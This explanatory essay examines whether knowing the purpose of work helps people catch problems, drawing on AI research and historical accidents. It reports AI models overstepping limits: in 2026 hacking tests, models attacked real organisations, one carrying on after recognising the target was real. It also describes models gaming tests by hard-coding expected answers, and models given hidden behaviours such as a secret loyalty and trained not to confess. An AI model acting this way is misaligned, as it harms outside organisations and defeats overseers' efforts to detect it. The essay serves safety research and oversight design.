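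Betley and colleagues also made two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the same insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset produced broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues suggested that the insecure answers no longer implied bad intentions, since the user had a good reason for wanting them.

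Two data files with identical answers can therefore have very different effects. A reviewer who saw only the answers, perhaps because the requests came from customers and were kept in another compartment, could not tell the files apart.

In this experiment, though, the stated purpose was part of the model's training text, and the model's behaviour changed. Betley and colleagues did not compare engineers who knew a purpose with engineers who didn't, so the experiment doesn't show whether knowing the purpose helps engineers judge a change. If a company gave its staff a good reason for a bad file without changing the file, the file would still be unsafe.

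Later work has weakened the finding that training on the educational version does not cause broad misbehaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on that version still wrote insecure code about as often as the others, and that a system prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class brought back a small amount of broad misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1 per cent of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent, so the finding may not hold for every model.

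The same group trained GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, 20 per cent of the total, each contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and these went beyond bad recipes.

Anyone who had read the training file would think to ask the model about fish. A tester in another compartment, who knew only that she had a new model to check, would have no reason to. She would run the standard questions, get a clean result and report it honestly. Withholding the data from her would keep her from asking the one question that mattered, even though it could look like good security practice.

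Developers who suspect a problem may try to train it away, with some success. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 further examples of good behaviour, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt resembled the original coding data, about 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from a model that had never seen the insecure code. Developers who used only the standard questions would have missed this remaining misalignment.

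### Auditing the finished model

A company can also examine a finished model for signs of what someone trained it to do. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and challenged four teams to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four did. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, add that the successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only put questions to the model.

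This result fits the fish recipes and the number lists, but only one team failed, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The other teams had both weights and data, so the result doesn't show which of the two helped. All four teams also knew there was something to find. For an operator handling a routine change, the odds of that are more like 1 to 10,000, and she doesn't have days to investigate.

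Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained 56 versions of an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained them not to confess. One of the behaviours was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and could chat with it and use one additional tool. The agent then made ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any guess was right.

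With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second model to write many varied openings of plain text, which the suspect model then continued. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity, which require access to its weights, did worse than the best tool. They helped with some of the easier models but, on average, made the agent slightly less successful on the harder ones. Access to the weights therefore does not guarantee success. None of the tools let the agent search the training data. That data may have given the human teams of 2025 more of their advantage than the weights did, but nobody has measured the two effects separately.

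Sometimes the agent had the evidence and misread it. One model became increasingly excitable as a conversation went on. A tool gave the agent summaries that described this directly, but the agent attributed the behaviour to flattery. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The agent's tool pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles.

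Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis against evidence but hard to think of the right one. The odds formula doesn't show this difficulty, because a person must have a particular harm in mind to work out P(what is seen | harmful). An operator who has never imagined that an executive might want to suppress news of an investigation won't ask how probable her file would be if he did.

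Even a successful audit identifies a behaviour without revealing its purpose. In one case, a research team gave a model a bias towards Russia to practise finding it. An agent correctly reported the bias, but its report didn't show whether the bias came from a research exercise, an employee or the training data.

### What code reviewers need to understand

Programmers have long inspected one another's changes through code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, studied this practice at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers as they reviewed code, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

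The programmers' most popular reason for doing reviews was to find defects, which 44 per cent ranked first. But only 14 per cent of the 570 comments were about defects, mostly small logic errors. Five of the 570 were about security. Comments about making code tidier or more readable were twice as common as those about defects.

Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to a lack of understanding, the difficulty that came up most clearly in their interviews. A senior developer said the hardest part of a review was "understanding the reason of the change", and a tester said reviewers most needed to know what had prompted the change. In the survey, programmers said finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other aim of review. About 82 per cent said reviewers who already knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle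 faults.

Reviewers at Microsoft had other ways to learn what a change was for. They read the author's description, ran the code, sent emails and, in 20 to 40 per cent of cases by their own account, talked to the author in person. An AI company with strict compartments could block most of these. A reviewer might still be able to run the code, but she might not know who the author was, and the author might not be free to explain.

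The study doesn't measure how many defects the reviewers missed, so it can't show that they would have caught more if they had understood the changes better. A low share of comments about defects could also mean the code was good. Bacchelli and Bird consider other explanations, including that their sample was too small, but prefer their own because the interviews, the survey and the comments all support it. The programmers were also reviewing ordinary work from colleagues they had no reason to distrust. A deliberately misleading change would presumably be harder to understand.

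### Telling reviewers what to look for

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a more recent experiment, tested whether a hint helps reviewers find security flaws. The researchers asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. They had planted two flaws in the code. One was an error that would write a user's password and email address to a log file. The other was the use of MD5 to protect passwords, which specialists have known to be unsafe for years.

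Some participants received no special instructions, and others learned that the researchers were interested in security problems. This hint raised the share who found the logging flaw from 3 to 46 per cent, and the share who found the use of MD5 from 21 to 61 per cent. Braz and colleagues estimated that it increased the overall odds of finding a flaw eightfold. Two further groups got both the hint and a security checklist, but neither did significantly better than the group with only the hint, even though the researchers had tailored one of the checklists to the flaws in the code.

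Everyone saw the same code, so the hint changed only what people noticed. In the odds formula, "what is seen" depends on the reader as well as the code, and a clue with a high ratio doesn't help someone who misses it. The only person who found the logging flaw without a hint worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs, so his employer had in effect already given him the hint.

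Several participants who got no hint and missed the flaws said they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. Three said that spotting the MD5 problem wasn't their responsibility, and one of them wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." An operator who sees only one piece of a divided project can easily assume the same.

The hint told reviewers what kind of problem to look for, but not what the code was for. They could guess that, because it is obvious why a website registers users. An engineer with an unexplained data file has no hint and less chance of guessing its purpose. Even with the hint, more than half the reviewers missed the password leak in a short piece of code that they had agreed to read carefully.

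### What inspection does catch

Inspection works well on changes that would be wrong whatever their purpose. No project needs a grader that marks correct answers as wrong, or a website that writes passwords into its logs, so a reviewer who notices one of these can object without asking what the change is for. Most of the defects that the reviewers at Microsoft reported were of this kind, such as a wrong condition or an overlooked case. A curator would need to know some chemistry or cookery to see what was wrong with the file of poisonous fish recipes, but nothing about the project.

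Reading can also reveal a hidden preference if the data are ordinary prose, which gives a reader far more evidence than numbers do. In a variant of the subliminal experiments, the teacher answers everyday requests instead of continuing lists of numbers, and the researchers remove any answer that seems to mention what it was told to favour. Feng and colleagues report that subtle traces survive the filtering, and that both people and language models acting as judges can often find them by reading the data.

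Simple testing is enough to find a behaviour that the model shows all the time. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent reliably identified models that flattered users, promoted themselves or tried to form emotional bonds, just by chatting with them. It recognised the models that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64 attempts. It rarely caught a model that gave researchers from the AI company Anthropic nothing but praise and behaved normally with everyone else. It caught this model more often when it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to check how the model treated such users.

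Reviewers can also catch a change that doesn't match its description, if it has one. A developer at Microsoft complained to Bacchelli and Bird that people describe a change as doing one thing when it also does several others. He knew this because he could compare the code with what people had said their changes were for.

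## Do people do better work when they know its purpose?

General Groves believed that workers who knew less about the atomic bomb would concentrate on their own jobs. The opposing view is that people who know what their work is for try harder, catch more mistakes and cope better when their instructions stop making sense. A stronger argument for telling people little comes from software engineering, where a well-designed system lets each person do their part correctly without knowing about the rest. Each side is right about some tasks, and an AI company has both kinds.

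### The punched-card operators at Los Alamos

The best-known story in favour of telling people what their work is for comes from Groves's own project. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, operators used IBM punched-card machines to simulate how different designs would implode. They carried decks of cards between machines that added, multiplied and sorted, and each trip round the room advanced the simulation by one small time step. Most of the operators were soldiers with technical training, but nobody had told them what the numbers meant.

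The physicist Richard Feynman took charge of the work in early 1945. He recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that the group had finished only three problems in nine months. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got special permission from the security staff for Feynman to give the operators a lecture about what they were doing. They were thrilled ("We're fighting a war!"). They started working at night without supervision, improved the methods and invented several of the programs. The group then finished nine problems in three months.

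One of their improvements was a faster way to correct errors. The group used to go back and repeat the work when a machine made a mistake. The operators noticed that a wrong number on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, so they ran a small deck of ten cards around the error. The small deck went round faster than the full deck of fifty, and they could correct the full deck without stopping it. To think of this, they had to understand how the numbers depended on one another, but they didn't need to know that the calculations were for a bomb.

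Feynman was speaking from memory, and his figures don't match later histories from the laboratory. According to Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, the group had finished eight problems by the end of 1944, about nine months after the machines arrived. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, writes that the lecture probably took place in April 1945 and counts 12 problems from April to July. On these figures, output rose from a little under one problem a month to three, a large improvement but much smaller than the ninefold one Feynman remembered.

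Other things had changed besides the lecture. Feynman also credits a system of coloured cards that let the group run two or three problems at once, and Archer calls this a major part of the speed-up. It could account for most of a threefold rise. Lewis treats the cards as something the operators devised because they now knew what they were working on. That may be so, but anyone who saw an idle machine could have had the idea, so the lecture may have helped by making the operators care more about the work. The group also had faster multiplying machines from November 1944 and a new boss whom the operators preferred to the old one. It had finished nothing in March, so April was likely to be better anyway.

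Upstairs, a group of about 25 people with desk calculators got no such lecture, although some were married to scientists and may have heard more than they were supposed to. They did calculations for the whole laboratory, including parts of the implosion problem that were too complicated for the machines. Their supervisor wrote out every operation on a form and specified how many digits to keep, and they ran the more important calculations twice. Judging from Lewis, this worked well. Nobody knows whether a lecture would have made them faster, but they could evidently do essential work without one, because somebody who understood the problem gave them complete instructions and checked the results.

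### Tumour cells and "objects of interest"

An experiment can separate the effect of knowing a task's purpose from the effects of other changes, such as a new boss or a faster machine. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. The workers, who didn't know they were in an experiment, had to click on the exact centre of every cell in a medical image. Each image had 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the next 9, and so on down to 2, and workers could stop after any image.

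The researchers assigned the workers at random to three groups. One group watched a training video that thanked them for their help and explained that they were marking tumour cells for medical researchers. Another watched a video that called the cells "objects of interest" and gave no reason for the work. The third group got no reason either, and learned that nobody would keep their labels.

| What the workers heard | Workers | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked to within two pixels |
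|---|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose, with thanks | 845 | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| No purpose | 798 | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| No purpose, and the labels would be thrown away | 828 | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

Workers who were told the purpose were about 23 per cent more likely to label five or more images than those given no reason, but they were hardly more accurate. The last column averages over workers. When Chandler and Kapelner analysed the images one by one and allowed for country, the advantage in accuracy shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. For the Americans alone it was 3.9 points, on the edge of statistical significance. Workers who expected their labels to be thrown away were 7.2 points less accurate, but this is weak evidence about the effect of knowing the purpose, because they had no reason to be careful.

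The researchers gave the purpose and the thanks together, so it isn't clear which got people to do more. Some workers in the second group also guessed that the objects were cells, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. The stated purpose was also partly false, because the workers were labelling the same ten doctored images repeatedly for an economics experiment. A company could presumably get the same extra effort from its staff by giving them a false purpose.

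The instructions probably explain why accuracy barely changed. The centre of a cell is in the same place whether or not it is a tumour cell, so knowing the purpose didn't help workers decide where to click. The experiment is therefore good evidence that knowing the purpose of work can motivate people, at least in short jobs for strangers, but a poor test of whether it helps them make decisions.

### The case for not needing to know

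The computer scientist David Parnas gave the classic argument for dividing a program so that people can work on one part without knowing about the others. In *On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules* (1971), he compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes a list of titles, makes every version of each title that you can get by moving words from the front to the end, and sorts all the versions alphabetically.

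In one design, each part of the program, or module, does one step: reading the titles, shifting the words, sorting or printing. The modules all use the same tables of data, so every programmer has to know how the tables work. If someone changes how titles are stored, almost every module has to change too. In the other design, only one module contains the details of how titles are stored, and the others call it to get a particular character of a particular word. The programmer who writes the sorting module can ignore storage, and the programmer in charge of storage can redesign it without telling her. Parnas called this information hiding. He argued that teams could start working separately much sooner, since they only had to agree on what one module could request from another.

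This argument rested on one small example, but programmers have since built a great deal of software this way. The argument is a real objection to the idea that everyone should know everything, because an engineer who has to understand ten other teams' work before she can do her own won't get much done.

Parnas's argument supports secrecy less than it seems to. He wanted to stop a change in one module from forcing changes in the others, which doesn't require hiding what the program is for. He also drew the boundaries around decisions that were likely to change, whereas a security team draws them around whatever a thief would want, and these boundaries can fall in different places. A company might put its mixture of training data and its learning-rate settings in separate compartments because both are valuable, even though a change to one often calls for a change to the other.

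Information hiding works if each module's specification covers every input the module might receive, and somebody who has only the specification can tell whether the module meets it. The specification of a module that sorts titles comes close, because a tester can check that all the titles are still there and in alphabetical order. But somebody still has to decide where to put "Å", which Danish readers expect at the end of the alphabet and English readers near the beginning, so it helps to know who will use the index.

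### Why data and graders are different

Training data often don't meet this condition. A company can specify a data file's format, the length of its answers and the absence of personal details, and a program can check all three. But the company wants the file for its effect on the model, which can be wrong even if the file passes every check. The lists of numbers that made a model favour cats would have passed these checks. Training examples also aren't separate in the way that Parnas's modules are, because they all adjust the same weights. One file can therefore change what the model learned from another, and its curator can't rely on an agreed boundary to prevent this.

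With a grader, the specification itself may be wrong. Suppose an engineer has to build a grader that scores a model's programs by the share of tests they pass. A model that copies the expected answers into its code gets full marks, exactly as specified. The engineer will see that something is wrong if she knows the company wants programs that work, but not if she has only the specification. The company could add a rule against copying answers, but the model might then find another shortcut. A grader is an attempt to write down what the company wants, so to check it she needs to know from some other source what that is.

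Human labels can depend on purpose too, in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose an annotator has to flag threatening messages, and she thinks there is a probability p that a certain message is a real threat. Let M be the cost of missing a real threat and F the cost of flagging a harmless message. Flagging is better when the expected cost of missing a threat, pM, is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − p)F, which means when

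p > F / (F + M)

If a flag only sends the message to a human moderator, a missed threat might be nine times as bad as a false alarm, and she should flag any message she thinks is more than 10 per cent likely to be a threat. If a flag automatically closes the sender's account, a false alarm might be four times as bad as a missed threat, and she should flag only messages above 80 per cent. She should therefore flag a message she thinks is 30 per cent likely to be a threat in the first case but not in the second. She couldn't work out which label is right by taking more care or getting more training in recognising threats.

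The company could give the annotator the threshold without telling her the purpose. This might be better in routine cases, because annotators who reason from the purpose may disagree with one another, and one who dislikes the purpose may object. But sometimes a user forwards a threat that somebody else sent him. A moderator would want to see it, but nobody would want to close the user's account. An annotator who knows what the flags do can decide whether to flag the message, while one who knows only the threshold has to guess.

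### When the plan stops fitting

Instructions cover only the situations their author thought of, which is why Feynman insisted that staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant learn the reasons behind their safety rules. For the same reason, US Army commanders include a statement of intent in their orders. The statement gives the purpose of the operation and the result they want, so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan fails.

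Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, tested how well this works in four battalions. Each battalion commander wrote orders for a defence and a possible counterattack, and four company commanders under him based their own orders on his. Each company commander then received two reports of unexpected events. In one, his company couldn't complete its task but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, it had succeeded easily and he had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders had separately described what they would expect each company commander to do.

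The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent. Three of those 17 matched only by luck, because the officer had misread the situation. In three others the officer had decided on something substantially different, but the commander counted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". That leaves 11 matches out of 32, or about a third. Officers who had worked for their commander longer didn't seem to do better.

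This result gives reason to doubt that a line about purpose on a change request will be enough. It doesn't show that the line is useless, because every company commander had a statement of intent, which left no group for comparison. Officers whose decisions matched what their commander expected had specifically referred to the statement, and those whose decisions didn't match generally hadn't. Some in the second group stuck to their assigned mission even when events elsewhere had put the larger goal at risk. Consulting the statement may have helped, or better officers may be more likely to consult it. The decision the commander expected also may not have been the best one.

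Some statements of intent are also bad. On one training exercise, a brigade commander wrote a long statement that mostly told each unit where to go. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify it, he replied in frustration that if the battalion didn't get its task right, another unit would not be able to get through. This reply was much more useful, because the battalion commander now knew what his task was for and what would count as failure.

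People who understand the goal can still fail to coordinate. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders a target and a lot of freedom, and at one point a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Similarly, if two engineers both know that a model's answers are too long, one may change the grader and the other the training data, and together they may make the answers too short.

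### What the documents leave out

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, doubted that anyone could write down everything a programmer needs to know. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main aim of programming is to build the programmers' understanding of how their program handles the problem, and that the program comes second. He called this understanding a theory. Programmers who have it can explain why each part of the program is the way it is and how to fit in something new.

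Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group of programmers wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it. The second group was highly motivated and had the full code and documentation. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that did not use facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. The original programmers saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. According to Naur, the patches would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the original group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

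The people who judged the patches had produced the original design and may have been fond of it. No one ran a second compiler project for comparison, either. But the example is awkward for both sides of the argument about secrecy. Nobody had kept anything from the second group, so a company that opened all its files to every engineer could still have Naur's problem. Talking to the people who had built the compiler did help, and strict compartments make that difficult.

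Naur also wrote that a program "dies" when such a team breaks up, although it may keep running and giving useful results. This becomes apparent when somebody asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently. A filter for training data could be dead in this sense for years before anyone noticed.

Parnas and Naur disagree less than they seem to. A programmer can use a well-specified module without knowing why its author built it that way, but may need some of the author's understanding to modify it safely. Operators at an AI company by definition make modifications, so they may need this kind of understanding.

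### The tasks where purpose matters

None of these studies looked at engineers changing AI systems, so any estimate of how much purpose matters there rests partly on judgement. Knowing the purpose matters mainly when a different purpose would call for a different action. An engineer who deletes exact duplicates from a set of training documents would delete the same ones whatever the documents were for, though she might enjoy the work more, and do more of it, if she knew the reason.

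An engineer told to delete near-duplicates from a dataset has to decide whether reworded copies count, and that depends on the purpose. A company that wants to stop its model from memorising news articles would delete them, while one that wants to teach the model to paraphrase would keep them. Knowing the purpose also helps people set the threshold for a filter, write guidelines for annotators and decide what a grader should reward. It helps with almost any task once something unexpected happens. If a file turns out to be corrupt an hour before a training run, an engineer who knows why it was included can judge whether to start without it.

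An annotator often needs to know very little about the purpose of her work. She needs to know that a flag closes an account, but not what the company plans for the product. Deciding what to share is harder when the information that would help is also the information being kept secret. For example, a set of maths problems might be meant to test a new way of teaching a model to check its own work. An engineer who removed the problems with wrong solutions, thinking she was cleaning the data, might remove the ones the method needs. A rule against removing anything would prevent that mistake, but it would also keep genuine errors in the data.

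## What mistakes have followed when information did not reach the people who needed it?

Accident investigators often find that somebody knew about the danger but the people who faced it did not. The person who knew may have kept it secret, told someone who did nothing, or not realised that anyone else needed to know.

Accidents can show how a missing fact causes harm, but not how often, because they are a biased sample. Nobody investigates the many days when workers knew very little and nothing went wrong, or the thefts that never happened because a spy couldn't find the right person to bribe.

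### Uranium and water at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project's plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, from the much more common uranium-238. According to Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below*, the Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb would need. The officers in charge concluded the plant was safe because it would never have that much in one place.

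They had not accounted for water's effect on uranium. In a chain reaction, neutrons from one splitting atom split others. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235 than fast ones, so purified uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction with a small fraction of the amount a bomb needs. The solution wouldn't explode like a bomb, but it could give off enough radiation to kill the people around it.

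Physicists at Los Alamos knew about the effect of water, but they didn't know how the Oak Ridge plant handled its uranium. Nobody put the two facts together until one of the physicists, Emilio Segrè, insisted on visiting the plant and saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they would treat the purified material the same way, and they saw no reason not to. His colleagues then calculated how much uranium could safely collect in different parts of the plant, and Feynman went to explain the results. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if anyone objected, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there understood the danger. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and let him go ahead.

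Feynman heard about Segrè's visit second-hand, and his figures for the computing group at Los Alamos were quite inaccurate, so the dialogue may be embellished. *Feynman's War* (1998), by the historian Peter Galison, supports the outline of the story by describing the safety recommendations Feynman drew up for uranium at different degrees of enrichment.

Secrecy was plainly to blame here, since the physicists had a fact the plant needed and the Army's rules kept them from sharing it. Knowing part of the physics also left the officers worse off, because the figure for a bomb gave them a reason to feel safe. A looser rule about what Oak Ridge could learn might not have been enough, because until Segrè's visit nobody at Los Alamos knew there was anything to tell.

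### The warnings before Chernobyl

In November 1975 a fuel channel ruptured in a reactor at the Leningrad nuclear plant while operators were bringing it back up to power. The reactor was an RBMK, the same Soviet design as the one that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. The accident exposed a weakness in the design that, under some conditions, made the reactor's power rise when the water in its core turned to steam. *INSAG-7* (1992), the International Atomic Energy Agency's revised report on Chernobyl, treats the Leningrad accident as a warning whose lessons did not reach the operators of other RBMKs.

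The control rods had a second weakness. They absorb neutrons, so lowering them into the core should reduce the power. But a graphite section hung below each rod. When operators lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the power there briefly rose. This hardly mattered if many other rods were already in the core, but on the night of the Chernobyl accident, the operators had withdrawn nearly all of them. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the descending rods probably added to the surge that destroyed the reactor.

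The plant's instructions required the operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, but they let the number fall well below that. According to *INSAG-7*, they understood the rule as a way of keeping power evenly spread through the core. Nobody had made clear to them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. People under pressure to finish a test may well break a rule about even power, but they would be less likely to do so if they knew that breaking it could make the emergency shutdown increase the reactor's power.

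Soviet officials' habit of keeping nuclear accidents secret is the usual explanation for the operators' ignorance, but it fits the 1975 accident better than what happened in 1983. That year, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed the problem with the rods directly. The chief designer's organisation told the other RBMK plants about it and promised to change the design. It did not do so, and the plants did not add the precautions it had recommended to their operating instructions. According to *INSAG-7*, people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

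The 1983 warning got through despite the secrecy, but it had no effect because nobody turned it into an instruction that explained the reason for it. *INSAG-7* lists the poor exchange of safety information among operators and designers as one of several failings, along with the design itself and weak independent review, so the reactor might still have been unsafe even if the Soviet Union had published every accident report.

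### What Boeing left out of the manual

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aeroplane's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the aeroplane met the air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly. Two aeroplanes crashed this way, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

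*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a US House of Representatives committee, describes a 2012 simulator result that Boeing did not give to airlines or to the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software activated unexpectedly, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

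In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Around that time, Boeing's engineers were making MCAS much stronger. It could now move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and it could act at low speeds. The FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed did not learn of the change. The technical pilot apparently didn't know either. That November he encountered the stronger version in a simulator and told a colleague that he had unknowingly misled the regulators. A jury later acquitted him of fraud.

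Boeing had commercial reasons to keep quiet about MCAS. Airlines wanted an aeroplane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised one airline, Southwest, a discount of $1 million per aeroplane if such training proved necessary. In 2013 Boeing employees had noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function could mean more certification and training. Fear of theft had little to do with the secrecy, because a rival would have gained nothing from learning how far MCAS could move the tail. The technical pilot's surprise suggests that people inside Boeing also went uninformed simply because one group changed something and did not tell another.

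After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and the FAA ordered them to give pilots instructions for dealing with a failure, but this didn't prevent a second crash. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, as instructed, but couldn't move the tail by hand at high speed. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Pilots would have had a better chance if they had known about the software sooner and had time to practise. It would probably have mattered more if the regulators had known, because they could have insisted on a second sensor before anyone flew the aeroplane.

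### A minus sign at OpenAI

A well-documented early case in AI involved no secrecy at all. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI described how they trained language models to write the kind of text that people prefer. Labellers compared samples of the model's writing, and a grader trained on their choices gave each text a score, r. The training software then adjusted the language model to maximise

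r − β log(π/ρ)

where π is the probability the model now gives to a text, ρ is the probability the original model gave to it, and β is a positive constant. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which wrote fluent English. Without it, the model could find strings of nonsense that happened to score well.

During one training run, an engineer tidied the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward r. This would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as low as possible. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

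The labellers were awake and could see the text getting worse. They could report it only by giving the text low ratings, which the software treated as a reason to produce more of the same. Following their instructions more carefully therefore made the wrong signal clearer. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that labellers should have had a way to stop the training, like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the production line.

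The paper doesn't report whether any labeller suspected a fault. A labeller who knew that the researchers wanted pleasant text would have had good reason to suspect one, but one who knew only how to rate samples might have assumed that the company was collecting examples of bad text for a filter. The bug caused the harm, but the harm lasted all night because the people who understood the purpose weren't looking at the text, and the labellers who were looking at it had no way to report a problem except through their ratings.

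### A test network with an open door

In 2026 several AI companies found that their models had attacked real organisations during tests that were supposed to be sealed off. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by a contractor, Irregular. In these exercises, a common way to measure hacking skill, a tester hides secret information on a computer and asks the model to break in and find it. Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during the tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

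The fullest account of the first discoveries is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Its automated search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company came across those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

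| Anthropic model | What it did | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and obtained several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package that ran on 15 real systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
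| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this incident in the same depth |

The test machines were connected to the internet, but Anthropic had told its models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic put the error down to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and reported that neither side had known about the open connection until July.

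*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, also describes the internet access as unintentional. It focuses on the exercise with the fictional company, in which the model was supposed to help a malicious employee steal data from his employer. Irregular's engineers had invented the company's name and believed it matched no real one. They usually check such names, but this time the check missed a little-known website. The models' instructions included addresses for the target inside the test network, and in the vast majority of runs the models attacked only that target. In a handful of runs, they found the real website and attacked it instead.

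OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its own incident with Irregular. It said the exercises were "intended to be isolated from the internet" and that a fictional target's name matched a real domain (quoted on Willison's software blog, 2026).

### Misunderstanding or broken instruction?

These accounts agree that nobody meant to leave the connection open, but they differ on how it happened. One explanation is a misunderstanding, which suggests that the two companies had different ideas about the set-up and never noticed the difference. But in documents for its stock-market flotation, Anthropic told investors that its testing partner had left the access on even though the instructions required it to be off, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

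If so, the information did reach Irregular, and somebody failed to act on it. The remedy would be to test the connection before each run, which would catch the error whoever made it. If the companies had misunderstood each other, a written description of the set-up, approved by both, might have been enough. Irregular now plans to agree each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its customers in this way, which suggests that the old arrangements were unclear. A company preparing to sell shares also has a reason to blame its contractor for the error, so the later account isn't necessarily more accurate.

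Irregular has not settled why the names clashed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that it had given three explanations: human oversight, the real site not being widely known, and the risk that new websites appear after an exercise has been written. He told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that only one of these could be the actual cause, and that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's post. Irregular's plan to recheck names before every run would help mainly with new websites.

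None of the companies has blamed confidentiality, but the division between firms may have made the problem harder to notice. Irregular says several of its customers had trouble because of the exercise with the fictional company. Rival AI companies presumably don't show one another transcripts of tests on unreleased models, so each would have seen at most its own few strange runs. Only Irregular could have seen all of them, but it had no system that picked them out. It estimates that they made up fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that the strange behaviour usually occurred hundreds of steps into a run.

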